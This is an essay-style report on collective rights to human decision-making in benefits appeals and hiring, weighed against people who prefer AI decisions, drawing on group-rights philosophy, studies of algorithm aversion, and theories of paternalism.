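# Collective Rights to Human Judgment and the People Who Prefer AI Decisions

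## What a collective right to human judgment is and whom it binds

A right to a human decision is a claim that a human should make a decision about a person, or at least be available to review it. Governments have written versions of this right into laws and AI guidelines as public agencies, banks and employers have begun using software to decide on benefits, loans and jobs. The best-known legal version is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, also lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay as endorsing the right. Most versions give the right to individuals, but a group can also claim it by arguing that its members would together lose something if machines made certain decisions about them. Such a claim conflicts with the wishes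 of any member who would rather have an AI decide.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a public agency hears 100,000 appeals a year from people to whom it has denied a benefit. Its 400 human judges decide 250 appeals each and get 15% of them wrong, meaning that a thorough re-examination would reverse the result. An AI system would get 8% wrong. The judges therefore make 15,000 mistaken decisions a year, while the AI would make 8,000. One claimant, knowing this, asks for the AI. The agency has the system ready to use but refuses, because the people the scheme covers hold a collective right to human judgment.

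How the refusal affects this claimant depends on the case. Errors can go either way, so someone with a weak appeal might benefit from a careless judge. Someone with a good appeal has more reason to want the AI's lower error rate, provided its mistakes don't fall mainly on good appeals.

Some writers would say that the claimant who asks for an AI decision is claiming a right. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, proposes a right to demand AI wherever it outperforms people, and a duty to deploy it. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, lists both a right of access to AI systems and a right to a human decision, but allows the public interest to limit the right of access. Others doubt the right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found no general justification for it, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better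 Decision* (2024) suggests that the public may in time call for AI decisions.

### Three forms of the right

Whether the right stands in the claimant's way at all depends on its form, and *The right to human decision* distinguishes three.

In the mildest form, an AI decides and the person may then contest the result before a human reviewer. The claimant in the appeals example could accept the AI's decision if content with it. A second form lets a person ask for a human in place of the AI, which the claimant would not do. Legal writers often call this "opting out" of automated decisions, but "asking for a human" is clearer here because dissenting members want to opt out of human judgment. The third form excludes machines from a whole class of decisions regardless of the claimant's wishes, and is the only one that necessarily binds a person who wants the AI.

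The word "necessarily" matters because human review can become exclusion. If a human with final authority reviews every case, even when nobody has asked for it, a human decides every case. Italy's 2025 AI law comes close to this. As Shany reports, it allows courts and public bodies to use AI to support their work, but the judge or official always remains responsible for the decision. A citizen's preference for an AI decision would not seem to change that. The third form, exclusion, therefore rules out AI making the final decision, but not AI assistance. The agency's judges could use AI to summarise files or check sums, and the claimant would still get a human decision.

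The milder forms do not entitle anyone to an AI decision either. An agency that had only ever employed human judges would violate neither. The claimant has a sharper complaint than that the technology is missing, because an AI is available and only other people's right keeps it from deciding.

### What changes when a group holds the right

A group does not hold a right merely because each of its members does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the example of a law that lets only members of an indigenous people fish in certain waters. If each member holds and uses the right separately, it is an individual right, though an exclusive one. Similarly, a statute that promised every claimant a human judge would give each claimant an individual right without creating a group right.

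The most influential test for a collective right comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who published it in 1986. It has three conditions:

- Some interest of human beings is weighty enough to justify placing a duty on somebody.
- People have that interest as members of a group, and it is an interest in a public good, which means a good that is open to all the members and that one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others.
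- No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the test with a city full of dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways cannot oblige the authorities to build a network of them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together perhaps can. The appeals system fits this pattern fairly well. One claimant's interest might justify one hearing before a human judge, but it could hardly justify keeping 400 judges in post and training their successors. If anything obliges the agency to do that, it is the combined interests of everyone the scheme covers. The collective right is therefore a right to the standing institution rather than to any particular hearing, so a member can consistently be glad that the judges exist and want the AI to decide their own case.

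Raz's test also depends on people's interests, not their wishes. A member who prefers the AI may still benefit from having human judges, and if so remains one of the holders of the right. The status of someone who gains nothing from human judges is less clear. On a view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shared interest may be all that makes a set of people a right-holding group. Someone without that interest would then be outside the group, even if formally listed as a member.

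Philosophers disagree about who holds a group right. On the corporate view, the holder is the group as a single entity with its own moral standing. A football club, for instance, has an interest in fielding its best team even when that means dropping a member who badly wants to play. On the joint view, the members hold the right together and none of them holds it alone. Its moral force comes from them, with no need for a separate group entity. Many defenders of corporate rights call them collective rights, but in this report a collective right to human judgment is a joint right.

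The difference matters for the dissenting member because a joint right binds only outsiders, not the people who hold it. *Group rights and shared interests*, a philosophical critique of the joint view, argues that if all the members together held a right against each member, each would hold a right against himself or herself, which makes no sense. A group that wants rights against its own members has to present itself as a corporate entity, which raises the old fear that individual members will cease to count on any matter that belongs to the group.

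A joint right binds the claimant indirectly. The members hold their right against the agency, which owes them a duty to keep appeals with human judges. The claimant has no duty to want a human judge and does nothing wrong by asking for the AI, but the agency cannot agree without breaching its duty to the others. The request is refused whether the duty falls on the agency or on the claimant, but where it falls changes what a defender of the right must prove. The defender must show that the group's claim on the agency outweighs the claimant's own, but need not show that the claimant owes his or her case to the group.

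A group can bind its members more directly by making a rule, as tennis clubs and democracies often do. Internal restrictions are limits that a group places on its own members in order to preserve itself. The worry about them mostly concerns groups that people are born into and cannot easily leave. A public benefits scheme looks more like one of those groups than like a tennis club, because someone who needs the benefit cannot take the appeal elsewhere.

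### Why one member cannot waive the right for all

To waive a right is to consent to losing its protection. On the choice theory, one of the two leading theories of rights, to hold a right is to control whether someone else must perform a duty, so the power to waive comes with the right. The other, the interest theory, ties rights to well-being and leaves it more open whether the holder can waive them. Still, in ordinary life people can release others from most of the duties owed to them. If the claimant had an individual right to a human judge, they could normally release the agency from its duty by saying "use the AI", and nobody else's right would change.

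Under a joint right, by contrast, the agency owes a single duty to all the members, so the claimant's consent can waive the claimant's own complaint but not the other members' complaints.

Under Raz's conditions, no single member's interest is enough to justify a collective right, but the group's combined interests can be far more than enough. In a scheme of this size, the right would therefore survive one member's change of heart. *Group rights and shared interests* compares holding a right jointly to lifting heavy furniture, which takes everyone's effort. Taken literally, the comparison would give each dissenting member a veto, which Raz's conditions do not require.

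The members could waive the right together, by a vote or through a legislature. The claimant instead wants an opt-out, which is permission to take one case to the AI while the right stays in force for everybody else. The logic of joint rights allows the group to give that permission but doesn't require it to.

*Group rights and shared interests* raises a harder objection to the way Raz's third condition adds up interests. The paper argues that sharing an interest does not make it weightier, but only increases the number of people who have it. The duty then rests on a sum of small interests, and it is not obvious that such a sum yields a right rather than a sensible policy. The problem is worse in the appeals example, because the interests on the other side can be added up too. If the mild interests of a great many people in having human judges count together, so do the interests at stake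 in 7,000 extra mistakes a year, and a family that wrongly loses its income has more than a mild interest. A defender of the right has to name a good that could weigh against those interests.

### What the right might protect

One good that a collective right to human judgment might protect is people's skill at judging. Judges learn by deciding cases and pass on what they have learned to newcomers. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even where an AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. One reason given is that turning to AI weakens the incentive to hire and train people for these roles. The essay predicts this effect but doesn't measure it, though an agency that could save 400 salaries by using AI would have a clear reason to hire and train fewer people.

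Another candidate is human authority over outcomes, meaning that a member of the society has the last word and can refuse to follow a bad rule. Susienka draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's idea that, in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to apply a harsh benefits rule to the person across the table faces that question every week. But that authority can be nominal. In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, which Susienka quotes, Karen Yeung warned that people who supervise automated systems may be reluctant to intervene and may end up mainly taking the blame.

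The right might instead protect members' equal standing, with every case going to the same judges on the same terms. An AI that decided everyone's case would be just as equal, but Susienka answers that identical treatment by a machine is still not recognition, which requires a judge who sees the person as a moral equal. That seems a fair answer for someone who cares about recognition, but it does not help someone who cares only about uniformity, which a universal AI would also provide. Uniformity is lost when some members go before judges and others before the AI.

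Small changes to the invented example can preserve some of these goods and not others. If the AI decides every appeal while the 400 judges stay in practice on mock cases, the judges keep their skill but lose their authority. Their skill decays if they sign whatever the AI recommends, even though they formally keep their authority. If 10,000 claimants go to the AI and 90,000 to the judges, each judge still hears 225 cases, which is plenty of practice, and humans can keep the power to overrule the AI. But members of the same scheme then face different decision-makers, with error rates of 15% and 8%.

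Skill and authority make up most of what one might call the group's collective capacity, its continuing ability to judge its own affairs through skilled people and working institutions. Skill can probably survive some opt-outs, but strict uniformity allows none. Whether authority can survive them depends on whether humans must exercise it in each case or only over the system as a whole. Recognition is different because it seems to be something a judge owes to the person being judged, and people can usually waive what is owed only to them.

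Even defenders of the right hesitate to impose it on people who prefer AI decisions. Susienka does not rule out AI judges for people who want them, such as those who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment. Shany would respect a clear preference for AI where possible and with proper safeguards, but holds that consent should not always be enough, for example in criminal cases and life-and-death healthcare decisions. Shany includes eligibility for welfare benefits among the decisions the right should cover, but not among the examples where consent is insufficient.

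Two questions remain about the claimant and others like them. Does a collective right to human judgment wrong dissenting members by denying them an AI decision? And can it let them opt out without destroying what it protects? If the agency could let the claimant opt out without making anyone worse off, its refusal would be hard to defend, however valuable the judges are. Even if it could not, the claimant might still have a grievance, because they would have borne a higher risk of error for other people's benefit.

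## Who prefers AI decisions, and when

The number of dissenting members matters. If only a dozen claimants in the appeals example wanted an AI decision, the agency could probably grant all their requests with little effect on its judges, but granting requests from half of all claimants would turn it into a different institution. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people's attitudes to algorithms, but most measure something slightly different from a claimant's request for an AI decision.

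Many of the experiments concern advice. A participant makes an estimate or a forecast, sees a recommendation from an algorithm or a person, and decides how far to follow it. The participant keeps control of the decision, which may be about something as remote as a share price. The claimant would instead hand over a decision about themselves. Someone can accept a computer in one of these roles but not the other. They may trust software to value a house but not to rule on whether they are too ill to work, while a manager who ignores a computer's sales forecasts might still prefer to have their own case decided by a computer than by a hostile official.

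### Taking an algorithm's advice

Two early findings on advice seem to conflict. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", a preference for a human over an algorithm, especially when the algorithm performs as well or better. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their result as people becoming less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it continued to outperform humans. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to an algorithm's judgment than to a human's. Both findings could be true of the same people if they start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust after seeing errors.

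Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst and his colleagues, who found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output. This was true even when the adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much. Claimants cannot adjust the decision of a judge or an AI, which is one reason to be cautious about applying findings about advice to appeals.

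Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier experiments, appeared in 2025. Both report their results as Cohen's d, a standard way of expressing how far apart two averages are:

d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual responses spread around their average. If people rate an AI at 4.0 and a human at 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is −0.5. Because the human's rating is subtracted from the AI's, d is positive when people favoured the AI and negative when they favoured the human.

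The first of the two, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people favour AI only when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. The effect size (Cohen's d, where positive values favour AI) was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly picked response to an AI would be more favourable than a randomly picked response to a human about 58% of the time when both conditions hold, and about 36% of the time when either fails. The responses include ratings as well as choices, so these percentages are not shares of people who would pick an AI.

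Greater capability alone seems to do little to make people favour AI. In a supplementary analysis that left out eight outliers, Qin and colleagues found aversion to AI where people wanted personal treatment, whether they thought the AI more capable (d = −0.43) or less capable (d = −0.36). Results also varied a great deal between studies. Even in the conditions most favourable to AI, four out of five new studies would be expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find aversion.

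MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it in therapy, medical diagnosis and job interviews, where they feel that a human can better recognise their circumstances. Benefits appeals would include both kinds of case. One appeal might depend on whether an official added up a household's income correctly, and another on whether a parent's illness excuses a missed deadline. The framework predicts that claimants would be fairly open to an AI in the first case and would resist it in the second, even if they believed it made fewer mistakes in both.

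The second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), pools 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. The average d was −0.21, a mild aversion to AI. Responses grew less negative over time, especially in judgments of the AI's competence, and aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies.

Despite that trend, experiments from 2025 and 2026 on being judged still find a clear preference for humans over an AI deciding alone. If the trend held for every kind of decision, a right to a human decision might soon protect something hardly anyone wanted, but consumers' responses to products and assistants are poor evidence about appeals. The two meta-analyses also disagree on some points, so neither average is a safe guide to a particular setting. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical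 robots than for disembodied algorithms, whereas *Not all AI is created equal* reports the most negative responses to robots.

### Letting an algorithm decide one's own case

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch come much closer to the claimant's situation. They asked people in the United States to imagine one of four decisions about themselves: a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, a disputed traffic fine, or a $15 coffee-shop gift card. They randomly assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm as the initial decision-maker. After reading about error rates, speed, cost and the information each would use, respondents could keep that decision-maker or switch to the other. The survey yielded 3,971 usable responses.

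When the error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human and 35% chose the algorithm, a large minority with no stated reason to prefer it. When people were told that both made few errors, the share choosing the human fell only slightly, to 60%.

Practical advantages changed the share choosing the algorithm much more. Averaged over the different error rates, 38% of respondents picked the algorithm when it matched the human on price and speed. The share rose to 47% when the algorithm was faster, 57% when it offered better terms (for example, a fine of $200 instead of $300 for a driver who lost), and 66% when it did both. Because respondents were only imagining these payments, the figures may overstate or understate how readily people would switch for money.

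Accuracy mattered as well. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% chose the more accurate. A claimant who wants the AI because it makes fewer errors is making the same choice as most of these respondents. But up to a quarter chose the less accurate option, and price could outweigh accuracy. When the algorithm made many errors and the human few, 17% chose the algorithm at equal prices and 34% when it offered better terms.

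Of the four decisions, the traffic fine most resembles a benefits appeal, because a citizen is contesting what an official has done. It also drew the least support for the algorithm, which 44% chose across all the conditions, compared with 50% for the clinical trial, 56% for the gift card and 58% for the loan. Bambauer and Risch read this as a mild preference for humans when more is at stake, but the loan doesn't fit that reading well, since it matters more than a coffee gift card. They suggest that respondents may have seen lending as a less subjective judgment. That would agree with Qin and colleagues' finding about personal treatment, since a loan application rests mostly on numbers, while a driver can explain what happened at the stop sign.

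The starting option strongly affected what respondents chose. At equal price and speed, 48% of those who began with the algorithm kept it, but only 28% of those who began with a human switched to it. In the invented agency's 100,000 appeals, the form's default alone would determine whether 20,000 cases went to the AI or to the judges. The starting option mattered less when people had a good reason to switch. Among respondents who started with a human and learned that humans made many errors and the algorithm few, 72% switched.

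These respondents were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who answered before chatbots were widely used. People who earn money through a website may be unusually comfortable with software. Yet more than twenty asked one of the researchers to overrule the survey software after it rejected them for failing an attention check and they lost their 50 cents. People who accept an algorithm before a decision can still want a human to review it if they lose.

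Job seekers put a high value on human involvement in a more recent experiment. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt recruited 1,919 people in the United States who were looking for work, and showed each of them eight pairs of hiring systems. The systems differed at random in six ways:

- who decided: the AI alone, a human after the AI had screened applicants, or a human whom the AI advised
- how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected: 10%, 20% or 30%
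- whether it explained its decisions
- whether applicants could ask for a human from the start
- whether a human would look again after a rejection
- whether an independent body had audited it for bias

Each time, the job seeker picked the system they would rather face. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised a system's chance of being picked. Human involvement raised it by 27 percentage points on average. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by almost the same amount, 28.5 points. Human review after a rejection added about 16 points, the option to ask for a human added 13, and a bias audit added 7.

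If 20 percentage points of accuracy make an option 28.5 points more likely to be chosen, the AI's seven-point advantage over the judges in the appeals example would add about 10 points, well short of the 27 for human involvement. This estimate is rough because Wang and colleagues warn against treating their effects as exchange rates, counted only wrongful rejections, and never told job seekers how accurate the human alternative was. Still, it suggests that an AI that halves the error rate would not automatically win over most claimants.

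The experiment also tested why people want these protections. The value job seekers placed on human review hardly changed with the system's error rate, and the same was true of being able to ask for a human. They valued human involvement slightly less at a 30% error rate than at 10%, though that result depended on the statistical method. If they wanted these protections only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. One explanation is that people care about standing and respect as well as results. Another, which the design cannot rule out, is that they doubted review would work in a system that made so many mistakes.

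People's objection to automated decisions also depends on which human would decide instead. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to rate the acceptability of human and automated decision-making in one of four settings. Each setting involved assessing a risk, such as a borrower defaulting, before an organisation made its decision. The percentages below are the shares of people who rated each option somewhat or completely acceptable.

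| Decision | Human decision acceptable | Automated decision acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

The preference for humans was large for jobs and mortgages, smaller for prison sentences, and absent for insurance. People rated automation about the same for insurance as for jobs and mortgages, but they rated humans much lower for setting insurance premiums. Some participants feared that employees under pressure to meet quotas would assess customers unfairly. Judges at a benefits agency might get similarly low ratings if they had a reputation for turning people away, and many more claimants could then want the AI.

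These ratings do not directly measure how many members dissent. Someone who finds both options acceptable may still prefer a judge, and someone who accepts neither may still prefer one to the other. This makes the prison figures especially hard to interpret, because fewer than half of the participants accepted even the human version.

### Applicants who could really choose

*Voice AI in Firms* (2025) gives evidence that people may prefer AI even when they have a job at stake. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines, which received about 70,000 applications between March and June 2025. The firm had a human interview some applicants and an AI interview others by telephone, and let the rest choose. Of the 13,079 who made a choice, 78% chose the AI.

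Convenience probably explains part of this. The AI could interview applicants whenever they liked, including straight after the invitation, whereas they waited longer for human recruiters. Applicants who did not choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked whom they preferred. Since the AI was already on the line, picking it was the easiest way to get on with the application. Even among those who applied in person at a recruitment office, where a recruiter asked them to choose, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely.

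Applicants whom the firm assigned to the AI interviewer received job offers slightly more often than those assigned to a human (9.7% against 8.7%). Nobody knew this when the experiment began, so it cannot explain why applicants chose the AI. The firm's own recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do no better or worse. Applicants with weaker test scores chose the AI more often, so an employer might learn something about applicants from their choice.

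The 78% is hard to apply to appeals, mainly because the AI in the experiment made no decisions. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the AI told applicants this at the start of the call. The equivalent in the appeals system would be an AI that took down a claimant's story and passed the transcript to a judge. A right to a human decision allows that kind of assistance, so a claimant who wanted it would not be a dissenting member. The experiment is good evidence that people will talk to an AI about something important to them, but much weaker evidence that they would accept its decision.

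*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cautions against generalizing these results, which come from a single provider, labour market and job family. Even in this setting, when the firm assigned applicants to the AI without a choice, about 5% of the interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it.

A second field experiment tested AI as the assessor. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and invited 2,535 of the applicants to record answers to interview questions. They told about half that an AI would evaluate the recording and the other half that people would. The completion rate was three percentage points lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Having to record answers put off far more people than the AI did. Of those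 invited to record an interview, 40% finished it, while 68% of another group turned up for a live online interview with a person.

These applicants could not choose their assessor, only whether to continue or give up on the job, so someone who strongly preferred a human might still have finished the recording. But the result does show that, at least for these jobs, the prospect of an AI assessor does not drive large numbers of people away. This is a useful correction to opinion polls. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

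### Why stated and actual preferences differ

People who say they want human decisions and then choose an AI are often answering two different questions, so they need not be confused or insincere. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the most popular arrangement was an AI that makes suggestions to a human who decides. The recruitment firm in the Philippines offered something close to this, so a person could consistently choose its AI interviewer and reject a system in which the AI decided alone.

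The same pattern appears when people delegate their own tasks. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 adults in the United States about using AI agents in everyday life, from booking travel to managing their health. Many were happy for an AI to do much of the work but wanted to keep oversight or the final say. If that is the usual attitude, the same people will give different majority answers when asked about "using AI" and about "AI deciding."

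Surveys also tend to compare human and AI decisions with everything else equal, which is seldom the case in real life. In Bambauer and Risch's study, a majority preferred humans, but two-thirds preferred the algorithm when it was quicker and offered better terms. A claimant who needs money for rent might prefer a human judge in principle and still choose an AI decision tomorrow over a hearing in four months. Neither preference seems more real than the other, because the first is about who should judge and the second is about what the claimant would give up to have a human do it.

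The average preference in a group can also differ from the majority's. Suppose that 60 claimants out of 100 slightly prefer the AI and 40 strongly prefer a judge. On a scale that records strength of preference, the group's average leans towards judges, even though most claimants would choose the AI. Wang and colleagues warn that their effects are not majority preferences for this reason. A negative Cohen's d is also compatible with a large minority, and sometimes a majority, choosing the AI.

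People may judge AI decisions differently as citizens answering a survey than as applicants who need something. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' sample rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of the practice at only 2.85. In the Philippines, Jabarian and Henkel surveyed some of the applicants who had been free to choose their interviewer. Of those who thought AI would have a negative effect on them at work, 65% had picked the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected a positive effect. Only about one in seven of the applicants who received the survey completed it, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a general dislike of AI was a poor predictor of which interviewer people chose.

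None of this supports a general rule that people say they prefer human judgment but in practice choose whatever serves them best. *Not all AI is created equal* found that aversion to AI shrinks as studies become more realistic, but Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did. To learn how many of its claimants would accept an AI decision, an agency would have to offer one to some of them. Even then, their choices might not be well informed.

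### Whether people who expect bias choose AI

People who think a human would be prejudiced against them might want AI decisions more than others do. Susienka's exception to the right to a human decision, for people who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment, seems to rest on this idea. It is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

Jabarian believes that the AI interviewer was popular with applicants in the Philippines for psychological reasons as well as for its convenience. In an interview for Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, he said that many applicants, especially women, reported feeling less judged by the AI, and that the perception of bias influenced behaviour even without evidence that recruiters discriminated. One result in the working paper fits this explanation. Among applicants who answered the survey after an interview,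 6.0% of those interviewed by a human said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI.

But the firm assigned people to one interviewer or the other, and the comparison measures how they felt afterwards, so it doesn't show whether those who expected discrimination chose the AI more often. It also rests on a few dozen reports in total.

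Results from other studies are mixed. Some of Bosri and colleagues' participants thought automation would help, and one wrote that the automated system "is not racist". Others expected it to learn discrimination from past decisions, which its apparent neutrality would hide. Minority participants were less accepting of automated prison decisions than other participants, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the two groups did not differ in the other three settings. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, men were somewhat more likely than women to choose the algorithm, the opposite of what Jabarian's remark would suggest.

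A proper test would ask people how fairly they expected a human to treat them, let them choose between a human and an AI, and check whether their expectations predicted their choices. None of the studies by Jabarian and Henkel, Bambauer and Risch, and Bosri and colleagues did this. Until someone does, a defender of opt-outs should not assume that the people most exposed to human prejudice are the ones asking for an AI. Some of them surely are, but others have as much reason to distrust a system trained on prejudiced decisions as to distrust the officials who made them.

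### How many members might dissent

No study has offered real claimants a binding AI decision on a public benefit, so any estimate for the appeals example involves some guesswork. The best starting point is Bambauer and Risch's survey, because its respondents chose who would decide. With no known difference in accuracy, price or speed, 35% picked the algorithm. When respondents started with a human decision-maker, as claimants at an agency with 400 judges presumably would, 28% picked the algorithm at equal price and speed.

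For decisions that depend on a person's circumstances, it therefore seems reasonable to estimate that about a quarter to two-fifths of people would prefer AI when it has no advertised advantage. Qin and colleagues' results support the lower part of that range, since people who wanted personal treatment tended to be averse to AI even where they thought it more capable. For decisions that people see as mostly calculation, half to two-thirds is plausible, especially if the AI is faster, and the survey found roughly that share for bank loans.

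Hiring is harder to classify. Seven or eight applicants in ten may accept an AI interviewer, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that far fewer would want an AI to make the decision alone. The evidence that people prefer AI decisions is weaker still for prison sentences. Only a third of Bosri and colleagues' participants found automated sentencing acceptable, which suggests that only a minority would prefer it. However, when Bambauer and Risch asked about criminal guilt in a pilot survey, the responses did not differ significantly from those about the traffic fine.

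To continue the invented example, suppose 40,000 of the agency's appeals depend on calculations and 60,000 on personal circumstances. If 60% of the people in the first group and 30% in the second wanted the AI to decide, there would be 42,000 dissenting members a year, 24,000 from the first group and 18,000 from the second.

The total would depend heavily on what the agency told people. If it said nothing about accuracy and sent everyone to a judge unless they asked otherwise, about 28,000 might leave. If it published the error rates of 15% and 8%, the number could be much higher. In the survey, 72% of those who started with a human switched after learning that humans made many errors and the algorithm few, although claimants might see a smaller gap between 15% and 8%. A long queue for hearings would also push the number up.

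People who prefer AI decisions would not all feel equally wronged if they were refused one. Someone who prefers the AI because it is quicker may not strongly object to an equally quick judge, so a shorter queue would settle their complaint without an opt-out. Only more accurate judging would settle the complaint of a claimant who wants the AI because it makes half as many mistakes.

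## The objection that the right is paternalistic

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent, as a state does when it makes motorcyclists wear helmets. A member who wants an AI decision and cannot have one may feel treated in the same way. In the invented appeals system, the objection has four premises:

- The decision is about the claimant's own case.
- The claimant is a competent adult.
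- The claimant prefers the AI for ordinary reasons, such as fewer errors, a quicker answer or fear of a prejudiced judge.
- The group refuses because it believes that human judgment is better for people like the claimant.

If it is wrong to overrule competent adults about their own good, the refusal wrongs the claimant.

A defender of the right might reply that an appeal never concerns only the claimant, since other people pay for the benefit. John Stuart Mill wanted people to be fully independent in conduct that concerns only themselves, and critics object that hardly any conduct does. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, avoids this difficulty by asking why one person interferes with another. On Groll's view, competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. Anyone else who acts this way needs their permission, which can be implied,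 as it usually is with a birthday present. The group's reason for refusing is then what matters, and it hardly matters that an appeal also affects taxpayers.

The scheme will also cover some people who cannot choose competently, such as young children and some people with severe dementia, and few people object to protecting them. But the objection concerns only those who can choose for themselves, and needing a benefit does not suggest that someone is incompetent.

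### Three definitions of paternalism

Whether some versions of the right are paternalistic depends on how paternalism is defined. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will promote that person's good.

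The agency may not be interfering with anyone's liberty when it declines to provide a service. In a similar case discussed by Groll, Fatima is losing her hearing but wants to go to a very loud concert, and she can get there only in her friend Rob's car. Rob hides his keys to protect her hearing. He violates no property right, because the keys are his, yet many people would call this paternalistic, and Groll thinks it wrongs her. Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, takes the opposite view of such refusals and cites Kant, who thought we may refuse people things they believe will make them happy if they have no right to demand them.

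The agency has less excuse than Rob, who merely declines to help. It puts the claimant's case before a human judge, and the claimant has nowhere else to appeal. Dworkin counts imposing requirements or conditions on people among the clear cases of interference. The agency seems to be doing that, since it controls the only route to the benefit and also determines who will decide.

Dworkin's word "only" gives the group an easier reply, because a refusal does not fit the definition if the group has any other reason for it, such as keeping its judges in practice. Dworkin wonders whether this makes the condition too strict, and asks what to say about a legislature that passes a law for paternalistic reasons when other good reasons for it exist. Grill suggests that opponents of paternalism should stop classifying rules as paternalistic or not. They should instead disregard every reason that appeals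 to the good of the person whose liberty a rule limits, and see whether the remaining reasons justify it. This works better than a label when a group adopts a rule for mixed reasons, because the group could not then defend the exclusion of AI by adding a weak public reason to a strong paternalistic one.

Seana Shiffrin's definition, which Groll quotes, is broader in some ways. Shiffrin defines paternalism as substituting one's own judgment or agency for another person's, on the ground that one's own is in some respect better. The substitution must concern that person's own interests or other matters legitimately within their control. The definition covers omissions as well as actions, so a refusal can count. As Grill points out, it also doesn't require the paternalist to aim at the other person's good. A group could therefore act paternalistically towards the claimant even if it wanted only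 to help other members.

Shiffrin's definition fits the appeals system in that case only if the choice of decision-maker belongs to the claimant. Patients can usually choose between doctors, but people who go to court don't normally choose their judge, because they would choose a lenient one. The claimant might answer that choosing between two standard procedures, both open to everyone, is different from picking a friendly judge. That is a fair answer, but it has to be defended before anyone can call the refusal paternalistic. On this definition, the charge of paternalism can't settle who should control the choice, because it already assumes that the claimant should.

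The central element of Jonathan Quong's definition of paternalism is the interfering person's negative judgment about someone's "capacity to effectively advance his or her own interests" (quoted in Turner 2024, *Paternalism at a Distance*). Quong has in mind failings of reasoning, willpower or emotional control, and thinks that acting on such a judgment denies a person's status as a free and equal citizen. A group would be paternalistic in this sense if it refused opt-outs because it thought claimants were too dazzled by technology to choose sensibly, but not if its only aim was to keep enough cases for its judges.

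Applying the three definitions to different versions of the right gives these results:

| Version of the right | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI decides, and the claimant may then ask for human review | No | No | No |
| The claimant may ask for a human from the start | No | No | No |
| No AI decisions, solely for claimants' own good | Yes, if refusing an available service interferes with liberty or autonomy | Yes, if the group thinks it judges claimants' interests better than they do | Yes, if the group doubts claimants' ability to choose well |
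| No AI decisions, partly for claimants' good and partly for other people's | No, because claimants' good is not the only reason | Yes, so far as the group substitutes its judgment about claimants' interests | Yes, so far as such doubts motivate the group |
| No AI decisions, solely for other people's good | No | Only if the choice is the claimant's to make and the group thinks its own judgment better | No |

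The milder forms of the right are not paternalistic under any of the three definitions, because nobody has to use the protection they offer. The objection therefore applies only to exclusion.

### How serious the insult is

Even where a rule is paternalistic, it may be less insulting than Quong supposes. Turner points out that everyone makes mistakes about their own interests, so telling people they have made one does not deny their equal moral status. A general rule that sends everybody to a judge also singles nobody out. If an official instead interviewed each of the 100,000 appellants in the example and let only the sensible ones use the AI, those rejected would have a personal reason to feel humiliated.

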